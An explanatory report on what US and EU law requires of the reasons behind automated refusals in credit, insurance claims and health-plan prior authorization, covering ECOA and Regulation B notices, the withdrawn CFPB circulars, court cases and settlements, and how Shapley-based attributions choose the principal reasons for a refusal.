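# What regulators and courts require of an automated decision's rationale in credit, insurance and clinical prior authorization

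## Background: three kinds of automated decision and four duties attached to them

Lenders, insurers and health plans use software to help decide whether a person gets a loan, a policy, a payment or a treatment. When the answer is no, the law in the United States and the European Union often requires them to give reasons, keep records or review the case. These duties developed separately in credit, insurance, health-plan and data protection law, and many are older than the models they now apply to. Anyone who builds or runs such a system therefore needs to know whether the system must be able to reproduce a past decision, whether the company must be able to justify it, or both.

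### Three decisions from input to outcome

A borrower asks an online lender for $12,000. (She, the homeowner and the patient who follow are invented, as are all their numbers.) The lender's software fetches her credit report and applies a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant. She starts with 500 points and gains 60 for having no missed payments. Her three-year credit history adds 35, where ten years would have added 90. Her card balances, at 85% of their limits, add 20, where balances under 30% would have added 80. Her total is 615 and the cut-off is 640, so the software refuses the loan and sends her a letter. Nobody reads her file; a credit committee approved the scorecard and chose the cut-off months earlier. Some lenders pass scores near the cut-off to an underwriter, and in those cases the software only makes a recommendation. US credit law calls the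 refusal an *adverse action*, a refusal or an unfavourable change of terms that triggers a notice. The lender must include a *statement of reasons*, a list of the specific principal reasons for the decision.

In insurance, a model may sort files without refusing anyone. Suppose a homeowner claims $8,400 for water damage from a burst pipe. A model trained on past claims gives his claim a fraud score of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because he bought the policy five weeks ago. Below 0.30, the software would have paid the claim automatically. Instead, it sends the file to an investigator, who visits the house, concludes that the pipe had leaked for months, and signs a refusal under a clause that excludes gradual leaks. That exclusion is the *rationale*, meaning the grounds on which the investigator actually decided. But the investigator visited because of the score, and a letter that cites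 only the clause omits this. When someone applies for a policy, a similar model can assign a risk class that then determines the price or the refusal, possibly without anyone signing the decision.

The patient's case involves *prior authorization*, a health plan's decision, before treatment, on whether to cover it. The usual test is *medical necessity*, the plan's standard for judging whether a patient's condition warrants the treatment. Her doctor requests an MRI of her lower back. The plan's criteria call for six weeks of physiotherapy first, unless there are warning signs such as numbness in the legs. Software compares the request with the criteria, finds only four weeks of physiotherapy, and cannot approve the scan. It refers the case to a nurse, who searches the notes for warning signs, and then to a physician, who signs the denial. If the form had shown six weeks, the software could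 have approved the scan without human review.

The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress on public insurance for people with low incomes, found much the same division of labour in practice. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) draws on interviews with states, plans and software vendors. Those that used automation to decide requests said their tools either approve a request or refer it, and people issue the clinical denials. One state let software deny requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form.

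How much a reviewer's signature protects patients depends on how carefully the reviewer examines the case. MACPAC warned that reviewers may skim, or that the software may present a case in a way that nudges them towards its answer. It also cited a Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of federal health insurance for older people. At one or more of the plans, denials of post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while automation was being introduced. The timing does not prove that automation caused the rise, and no study had yet compared denial rates with and without it.

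### How common the software is

The most complete count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. Sixteen states sent a questionnaire, mostly to large health insurers, with answers due in January 2025, and 93 companies replied. According to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of them (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their operations, and eight more were planning or exploring its use.

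The definition includes generalized linear models, a conventional kind of statistical regression, but excludes scorecards like the borrower's, which turn a person's characteristics into a decision using fixed points. So the 84% doesn't measure how many insurers automate decisions with plain rules, which MACPAC found to be the most common kind of automation in Medicaid.

Use somewhere in a company is also a long way from use in refusals. Of the 93 insurers, 76 sold major medical policies to individuals, and they gave NAIC these answers about coverage decisions:

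| Task for AI or machine learning | Using, planning or exploring (of 76) | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Determine whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Determine eligibility for benefits | 20 | 10 |

In the row on denial, nine companies (12%) were using, planning or exploring AI to deny prior authorizations, and only four of them were already using it. NAIC describes this in its own summary as 12% of companies using AI to deny prior authorizations, and the figure has since circulated in that form.

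Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work, reports the results in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). Among individual-market insurers, 29 answered yes about automatically deciding claims that showed no signs of fraud, and 38 about software that refers suspect claims. About 92% of health insurers used, planned or explored AI or machine learning models, compared with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. The car and home surveys left out the regression models that the health survey counted, so their figures are hard to compare with the health figure.

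All of this is what companies report about themselves. The same is true of a survey by AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, in which every Medicaid managed care plan said that AI never denies a request on clinical grounds without review by a clinician. Outsiders have little to check that claim against, since no federal rule requires states to ask their Medicaid plans about automation. The figures are also almost two years old. Since then, the federal government has begun a six-state pilot that tests AI for certain prior authorization decisions in traditional Medicare, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organization.

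### Explaining, justifying, reproducing, re-examining

An *explanation* is an account of how the company reached its decision, given to the person affected or to an authority. The borrower gets one if the letter tells her that her short credit history and high card balances lowered her score the most.

A *justification* shows that the decision was correct or permissible under the law, contract or plan that governs it. An explanation can be true without justifying the decision. Suppose the lender had written that it marked her down because her income came from public assistance. That might describe the scorecard exactly, but the lender would also be admitting a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US statute on fair access to credit, which forbids creditors to discriminate on that ground.

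*Reproduction* means running the same system on the same inputs and getting the same output again. For the borrower's scorecard, this requires only three facts about her, the table of points in force that day, and the cut-off. A successful rerun shows that the software behaves consistently and that the lender kept good records, but not that 640 was a lawful or sensible cut-off. *Reconstruction* requires less, because an auditor establishes what happened from stored records without rerunning the system. For either one, the company needs a *decision record*, which holds the inputs, the system version, the output, the human actions and the stated reasons for one decision.

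*Re-examination* means reconsidering a decided case through an appeal, a dispute, a human review or an external review. The reviewer may know things that nobody knew the first time. If the patient appeals after finishing her six weeks of physiotherapy, a reviewer can approve the scan without finding fault in the original denial, which may have been correct when it was made.

A decision can be reproducible without being justified, and the reverse is also possible. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator for employer health plans used an automated process to deny claims in bulk, without judging whether each treatment was medically necessary under the plan. The parties settled, with a fund to compensate enrollees. A fixed rule of that sort is highly reproducible, because the same claim will fail every time. But if the allegation was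 right, the denials lacked the individual judgement that would have justified them. In a simpler example, which a beneficiary advocate described to MACPAC, a coding error in a state's prior authorization algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people, and rerunning the algorithm would have repeated the error.

Conversely, a denial can be justified even if it can't be reproduced. Suppose the physician in the patient's case worked from a language model's summary of her chart. The vendor has since retired that model, and even while it was in service it could word the same chart differently on two runs. Nobody can reproduce the summary or repeat the physician's judgment exactly. But the file still holds the chart, which shows four weeks of physiotherapy and no warning signs, the criterion, which requires six weeks, and the physician's signed note applying the criterion to the chart. The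 plan can justify the denial from those documents alone, provided the law and the plan's terms allow the criterion.

### Which law applies, and how firmly it binds

Besides credit law, four bodies of law do most of the work:

- ERISA, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, is the US federal law that governs most employer-sponsored benefit plans, including their claims and appeals.
- Medicare Advantage rules govern what those private plans must cover and how they may refuse care, and they let software assist only where the plan weighs the individual patient's circumstances and a health professional reviews any denial on medical necessity.
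- State insurance regulation governs the policies, prices and claims handling of insurers doing business in the state, and in a growing number of states the use of AI in reviewing treatment requests.
- EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation, governs the use of personal data, and includes a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

The patient's MRI request could fall under any of the first three, depending on who pays for her coverage. As KFF explains, ERISA exempts employers that fund their own health plans from most state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. A state law that requires a human reviewer may therefore protect her neighbour but not her. Patients have also sued over algorithmic denials, and courts are still deciding those cases.

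Legal sources also differ in force. In the United States, a statute outranks a regulation. Agencies write regulations under authority from Congress, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and these regulations are legally binding. In consumer credit, the statute is ECOA and the regulation is Regulation B, which requires a lender's reasons to be specific. An EU regulation is comparable in rank to a US statute because the EU's legislature passes it and it applies directly in every member state.

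The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues an official commentary on Regulation B after publishing it for comment. Under the commentary, the reasons a creditor gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB states in the commentary's introduction that a creditor that follows it in good faith has a defence against civil liability, so lenders have a strong motive to treat it as the rule.

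Guidance, which ranks lower, covers circulars, bulletins and policy statements in which an agency tells the public how it reads the law or means to enforce it. Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that an agency can issue guidance quickly, without a comment period, and revoke it just as quickly, but that guidance generally does not bind anyone. Lawyers disagree about how far this last point holds for guidance that interprets a statute.

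Courts make the final decision on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended a forty-year practice under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still consider the agency's view, and the weight they give it depends partly on its reasoning and its "consistency with earlier and later pronouncements".

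The CFPB tested this ranking on 12 May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Two of them, Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03, covered the reasons a lender must give when it refuses credit based on a complex algorithm. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the acting director argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the compliance burden, and that nobody could claim to have relied on documents that were generally non-binding. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

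If the circulars created no duty, withdrawing them did not remove one, and a lender that stopped giving specific reasons the next morning would still have broken Regulation B. Lenders and borrowers did lose a published reading of how the duty applies to complex models. A court could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, though an agency's reversal weakens it. The CFPB also announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, while pointing out that other federal agencies and the states share much of its authority.

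Changing the regulation takes longer. The CFPB took no public comments on the withdrawal, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) by GAO, Congress's audit office. To amend Regulation B, it had to publish a proposal, which it did in November 2025, and then a final rule, which followed in April 2026. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, lists the rule's three principal subjects as disparate impact (neutral policies with discriminatory effects), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs. It does not list the reasons for a refusal as a principal subject.

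## The reasons a US lender must give for refusing credit

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it added the duty to give reasons. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recounted two benefits described in the Senate report on the amendment. Lenders who knew they must explain a refusal would be less likely to discriminate, and applicants would learn where their credit fell short or get a chance to correct a mistake in the lender's information. A false or empty reason neither discourages discrimination nor helps the applicant.

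### When a lender owes a notice

Under the statute, adverse action includes revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and declining to lend substantially the amount requested, as well as refusing credit outright. If the borrower in the earlier example had asked for $12,000 and the lender had offered $5,000, it would have to send her a notice unless she accepted the smaller loan. A lender must also send a notice when it cuts one customer's card limit, but not when it changes the terms for a whole class of accounts.

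CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, also covers exchanges before a formal application. It allows a lender that looks at someone's details and tells her what she could qualify for to treat the exchange as an inquiry, which needs no notice. But if the lender decides that it would not approve her and tells her so, it has denied an application. An online "check your eligibility" page can therefore trigger the duty to give notice.

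CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender also has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept. If the lender had enough data to decide and denied the application, it must give the real reasons and may not cite an incomplete application.

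The notice must be in writing and must state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the ECOA ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that leaves the reasons out of the notice may therefore have to state them 90 days after the refusal, so it must either store them at the time or be able to work them out again.

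A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the required notice and reasons orally. Businesses with revenue above $1 million and applicants for trade credit get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing. When a third party sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts no offer, each lender that refused must notify the applicant. A joint notice that gives reasons must show which reasons belong to which lender.

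### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling her that she scored 615 against a cut-off of 640 therefore doesn't satisfy the rule, even if that is why the lender refused her.

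The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually used. If the decision came from a scoring system, the lender may cite only factors the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. This applies even when a factor's connection with repayment is obscure, as in the commentary's example of "age of automobile".

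The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also does not have to justify the factor by showing that it predicts default, although other parts of ECOA may forbid using the factor. The lender may use any of several methods to identify the principal factors behind a score.

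Where both software and people take part, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the lender cites scored factors.
- If she passed the scoring stage and an underwriter then refused her, the lender cites what the underwriter reviewed, even if the score had counted the same facts.
- If her score fell into a grey band and an underwriter then refused her, the reasons must come from both.
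- If a rule calls for automatic denial, for example after a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor.

### How specific a reason must be

In September 1980 Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 of credit towards a BMW. The car dealer sent his application to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), which obtained his credit report. GMAC's credit supervisor thought his credit history was too short and too thin, because it showed no sustained monthly payments as large as those on the car. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC's system left out mortgage payments. The rejection letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient".

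The trial court found for GMAC, partly because the phrase resembled one on the model checklist of the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B. The Fifth Circuit reversed. A GMAC employee had acknowledged at trial that the phrase could cover many things, and Fischl couldn't learn from it what to fix or dispute. Using the checklist did not protect a lender if the entry it chose was misleading about the factors it had weighed. GMAC's staff had given Fischl fuller reasons by telephone, but the court held that this didn't make up for the letter's inadequacy. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider damages, which under ECOA can cover mental distress as well as financial loss.

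In reaching this result, the court quoted the Board's statement that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted. The result is compatible with that statement if a lender must name the specific factor but need not explain its effect. Fischl would have known what to look at if the lender had cited "length of credit history."

The limited other authority from the period also supports requiring specific reasons. In 1979 the Justice Department obtained a consent judgment that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from citing insufficient credit references without saying how they fell short. A Georgia court held in the same year that "type of bank references" was too vague. But in *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc* (1986), the Eastern District of Missouri found the Georgia ruling unhelpful because it contained no analysis of what specificity requires.

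### One notice that fails and one that passes

Here is a letter to the borrower that fails:

> We are unable to approve your application for a $12,000 loan. You did not meet our lending standards, and your score was below the minimum we require.

Both reasons are on the regulation's list of insufficient statements. This version passes as a statement of reasons:

> We have refused your application for a $12,000 loan. The principal reasons are:
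>
> 1. Card balances compared with card limits
> 2. Length of credit history

Under the lender's scorecard, the applicant lost 60 of the points available for card balances and 55 for her short credit history. She had no missed payments to count against her. The letter lists only the factors that lowered her score.

The applicant was 25 points short, so full marks on either factor would have got her the loan, but the letter doesn't tell her that. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to include this information, though a considerate lender would.

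A more tempting mistake is to write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a standard phrase that many refused applicants would believe. The phrase is specific, but the scorecard gives no points for income, so the stated reason is false and the notice does not comply.

### The separate disclosures about credit reports and scores

Lenders that use credit reports also have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). If a lender refuses credit based even partly on information in a credit report, it must tell the applicant and name the credit bureau that supplied the report, so that the applicant can find out what information the bureau holds about them.

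The information need not be negative. GMAC had marked this part of Fischl's letter as inapplicable, and the trial court agreed because it found nothing adverse in the report and reasoned that GMAC had refused him for what the report lacked. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because GMAC had still relied on the report. The report also wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and an account in good standing as only a credit inquiry.

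If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. It can list up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not necessarily the refusal. Suppose a lender accepts an applicant's bureau score of 700 but refuses the loan because her income is too low. The top key factor in her score might be "number of recent inquiries", which had nothing to do with the decision, so a lender that copied the bureau's list into its statement of reasons would misinform her.

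The source of the data matters more as lenders move beyond ordinary credit files. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. It points out that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it. In either case, ECOA requires the lender to give specific reasons for the refusal.

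### The two circulars on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concluded that a lender owes the same notice as any other even if its model is too complex for it to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It also concluded that the law doesn't permit a lender to use an algorithm if doing so means the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that after-the-fact explanations of a model only approximate it, and that the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

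The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. If the true reason isn't on the list, a lender can't tick the nearest entry and must change the form or write the reason in. Under the circular, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of establishment, its location or the type of goods. The Federal Trade Commission had alleged a similar practice in 2008, when it said the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

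The law firm Skadden's note *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) points out that the CFPB's commentary has not changed materially in more than 20 years and contains nothing written for AI models. This supports the objection that the CFPB's 2023 circular asked for more than the commentary requires, without the public comment that amending the commentary would need.

The objection is strongest on shopping data. A lender that may write "length of residence" can reasonably ask why it may not write "purchasing history". If the model scored visits to pawn shops, "purchasing history" hides the factor, as GMAC's phrase did. If it scored overall spending patterns, requiring the lender to name locations and types of goods comes close to requiring it to explain how the factor counted. The objection is weak on professions, since the model didn't consider projected income. The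 ban on ticking the closest listed reason was already in the regulation's appendix, and the Federal Reserve Board had issued a similar interpretation by 1983.

The circular also described its own legal force modestly, as a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties.

### What binds lenders now

When the CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, it said in its notice in the Federal Register (2025) that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes and added burdens outside formal rulemaking. It didn't say that either circular had misread ECOA, and the withdrawal also covered documents that might have read the law correctly. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which trains lawyers who represent consumers, responded with an article on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, NCLC (2025).

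Most of what the circulars required has a firmer source elsewhere:

| Requirement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give the specific reasons for the action taken | ECOA | In force |
| Give the principal reasons; a failed score or "internal standards" won't do | Regulation B | In force |
| Describe the scored factors accurately and omit no principal one | Official commentary | In force |
| Don't tick the nearest reason on the sample form | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
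| Don't use a model that prevents accurate reasons | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Name the profession, or the details of the purchases | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the notice rules. The abstract of CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists only the three subjects named earlier, with changes effective from 21 July 2026. The CFPB removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, according to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* explains that a separate rule on small-business lending, which took effect on 30 June, narrows the data that lenders must collect.

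### How enforcers have applied the duty to models

Shortly before the withdrawal, federal examiners looked at credit card lenders' scoring models, some of them built with machine learning, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that examiners found some lenders had not done enough to make sure their notices complied, and told them to test the methods they used to identify the principal reasons.

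The most detailed account of how notices go wrong comes from Massachusetts. In July 2025, two months after the circulars were withdrawn, the state Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the office bases its allegations about notices on ECOA and Regulation B. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

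According to the attorney general, Earnest's staff chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu when they declined an application by hand. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that Earnest's models scored, such as school rank, degree type and the average default rate at the applicant's school. When the true reason wasn't on the menu, staff picked another one. Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the applicant, without any insight into the model.

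The menu is the more instructive failure because it has little to do with complexity. Earnest's original model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Someone could have read off which variable hurt an applicant, but staff had no way to report it using the menu.

Earnest agreed to adopt methods for ensuring that its underwriting models are interpretable and for validating each reason on every notice. Both commitments go beyond the text of Regulation B, which doesn't prescribe a type of model, and they bind only Earnest. The federal change on disparate impact would now weaken the separate allegation that the school default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, but it doesn't affect the allegations about notices.

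### Whether a lender may use a model it can't explain

The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular that banned unexplainable models, but the argument for the ban rests on ECOA itself. The statute gives every refused applicant a right to the specific reasons for the refusal, and makes no exception for lenders whose software is hard to interpret. A factor that played no part in the decision is not a reason for it, so the statute requires accurate reasons even without the commentary. A lender that can't tell which factors led to a refusal can only send an empty notice or a guess it can't show to be right.

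This makes the refusal unlawful but doesn't ban the model. A lender doesn't have to give reasons for approving a loan on the requested terms, so it could use an opaque model to approve those loans. Sending the other applications to a human underwriter wouldn't remove the need to explain the model's score. When a score leaves an application undecided and a person then refuses it, the commentary requires reasons from both stages, so the lender would still have to say which scored factors counted.

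The lender could instead discard the score and have a simple scorecard, or an underwriter who never sees the score, decide the case afresh. The lender would then give the reasons for the new decision. The commentary doesn't discuss this arrangement, but it looks safer than asking staff to guess, as Earnest allegedly did, if the lender's reason-generating software fails on only a few cases. A lender whose model is opaque in every case would have to run a second underwriting system for every applicant the first one didn't approve.

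Neither of the two cases described here resolved the point, because a human underwriter refused Fischl and Earnest settled. A judge who takes it up will have to decide what it means to be unable to identify the reasons, which is usually a matter of degree. A lender may be unable to trace how its model combines hundreds of variables and still have good evidence that card balances mattered most for a particular applicant. The CFPB saw room for this in 2020, when its *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* described the existing rules as having "built-in flexibility", because lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted.

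That flexibility limits how much a lender has to say, but the reasons it gives must still be accurate. The 2022 circular's demand for validation also concerned accuracy, so the two positions are consistent. Neither position includes a test for how closely an approximation must match the model. If two reasonable methods give different top four factors for the same applicant, the lender has to decide which list, if either, accurately describes the refusal.

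## How reasons are computed from a scoring model

For points scorecards, the CFPB's official commentary allows lenders to choose the principal reasons for a refusal in either of two ways, even though the two can give different reasons for the same refusal. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and cites the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. The average may cover applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or everyone who applied. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these.

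### Points scorecards

Take an invented scorecard with three factors and a cut-off of 130. The applicant scores 85.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Credit age | 30 | 50 | 20 | 62 | 32 |
| Recent inquiries | 35 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 7 |
| Total | 85 | 135 | 50 | 154 | 69 |

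The applicant did worst on utilisation (the share of her card limits she is using) compared with people who only just passed, but worst on credit age compared with applicants in general. The lender may treat either as the leading reason.

The choice makes no difference on a notice with two reasons, because both factors appear and the commentary doesn't require lenders to rank them. It would matter if the lender gave only one reason, or if a longer scorecard had several candidates for the last reason on a four-reason notice.

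*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a common practice of comparing refused applicants with maximum or near-maximum values instead of averages. The sample letter in the previous section used this method to count the points the borrower had lost. The method favours factors on which the scorecard offers many points that few people earn, so a lender that uses it should check the results against one of the two averages.

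Subtraction works here because a scorecard is additive, so the points for utilisation don't depend on the applicant's credit age. Her shortfalls against the average points of people who just passed therefore add up to exactly 50, the gap between her total and their average total.

### Attribution when factors interact

A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, but the effect of one input factor can still depend on the others. High utilisation might raise the predicted risk slightly for someone with a twenty-year credit file and sharply for someone with a one-year file. The lender then has no fixed points for each factor to subtract, so it needs an *attribution*, a method that divides a model's output among its input factors.

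Nair and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, start with the refused applicant and a reference, meaning a profile that the model would approve. They divide the difference between the two scores using the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game:

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

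- *φₖ* is the part of the gap that the formula assigns to factor *k*.
- *N* is the set of all factors, and *n* is how many there are.
- *S* is any group of factors that leaves out *k*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it.
- *v*(*S*) is the model's score for a mixed record, with the applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the reference's values for the rest.
- The square bracket is the change in the score when factor *k* also switches to the applicant's value.
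- The fraction is a weight, in which 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. If the factors switch one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of *S* switch before *k*.

With two factors there are only four records to score. Suppose that a higher score means a higher risk of default, and that the model gives these results:

| | Reference's credit age | Applicant's credit age |
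|---|---|---|
| Reference's utilisation | 10 | 14 |
| Applicant's utilisation | 18 | 30 |

The gap to explain is 30 − 10 = 20. If utilisation switches first, it raises the score by 8, from 10 to 18. If it switches second, it raises the score by 16, from 14 to 30. Each order has a weight of one half, so utilisation gets ½ × 8 + ½ × 16 = 12. Credit age adds 4 if it switches first and 12 if it switches second, so it gets 8. The two parts add up to 20. On its own, utilisation would have added 8 and credit age 4. The other 8 arises when both switch, and the formula splits it equally between them.

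For an additive scorecard, the formula gives the same answer as the commentary. If the lender uses each applicant near the cut-off as a reference and averages the results, it gets shortfalls of 25, 20 and 5 for the applicant in the first example. This match is the best argument that a Shapley attribution can count as a "substantially similar" method, though the commentary doesn't explain how to extend its averages to a model with interactions.

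The number of mixed records doubles with each added factor, from 64 for six factors to more than a million for twenty. A lender can keep the calculation exact by combining related fields into a few groups. Otherwise it must estimate the values from a sample. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on the same formula, usually does this, and its estimates can differ between runs.

### The choice of comparison group

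Even an exact calculation depends on which applicants the refused applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this matters, using simulated credit records whose true default risk they knew. They took 400 refused applicants from each of five simulated populations and compared each one with 50 applicants who had passed by a small margin. They selected the 50 either at random from that group or by how similar the model treated them as being to the refused applicant. Switching methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals.

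Error in the model mattered much less. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same references, left the leading reason unchanged for 93% of applicants.

One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of the available card limit. Randomly chosen reference applicants also averaged 53% utilisation, so the missed payments explained the whole gap in score, with no contribution from card debt. Similar reference applicants had all missed payments too, but their utilisation averaged 27%. When the refused applicant was compared with them, card debt became the leading reason, with almost twice the weight of the missed payments. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in reasons was unusually large.

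The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet credit age ranked second among the reasons for refusal when the random references were used. This attribution was correct, because the simulation was designed to treat younger files as less risky when utilisation is high. A notice that said only "length of credit history" would satisfy the commentary, but this applicant would almost certainly have taken it to mean that their history was too short.

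Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for choosing comparison applicants close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused someone it might have approved, and one of the commentary's methods uses applicants near that line. Both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups came from a narrow band next to the line, so this advice doesn't settle which one the law should prefer. The random sample is closer to the wording of that method, which refers to the average of people who just passed and doesn't mention resemblance to the applicant. The commentary's other method would allow a much wider group that includes refused applicants.

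### Inputs that overlap

Correlated inputs can lower a real reason's rank enough to keep it off the notice. Suppose a missed payment adds 10 points to an applicant's risk score and high utilisation adds 7. If the lender's data record the missed payment in two fields and the model splits the effect evenly between them, each field gets 5 points and utilisation ranks first. Treating the two fields as one factor gives the missed payment its full 10 points again.

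Sudjianto and Burakov also group fields because some are calculated from others. Utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, so switching one of the three without the others would create a record that no applicant could have. The lender has to form the groups before it runs the calculation, because adding up the Shapley values of separate fields doesn't generally give the value for the group. Grouping makes the result less specific. "Revolving credit" could mean a high balance or a low limit, and a lender that groups too broadly may produce a reason as uninformative as "credit references are insufficient", which the Fifth Circuit rejected.

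Some versions of the Shapley method fill in missing values with ones typical of people who share the applicant's other characteristics, instead of taking them from a reference. A factor can then get credit for its correlation with other factors. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt from their simulated risk formula, the average evidence this approach assigned to it among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. A lender using this approach could therefore cite a factor that had no effect on the score, which the commentary doesn't allow. With values taken from a reference, an unused factor always gets zero because switching it doesn't change the score, but some of the mixed records will combine characteristics that rarely occur together.

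### Effects that belong to two factors at once

Shanklin and colleagues also question the equal split of joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation raise an applicant's risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley formula assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit report had overstated the applicant's utilisation, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

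Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. The commentary doesn't specify how to treat joint effects. A notice with four reasons would solve the first example because it could list all four factors.

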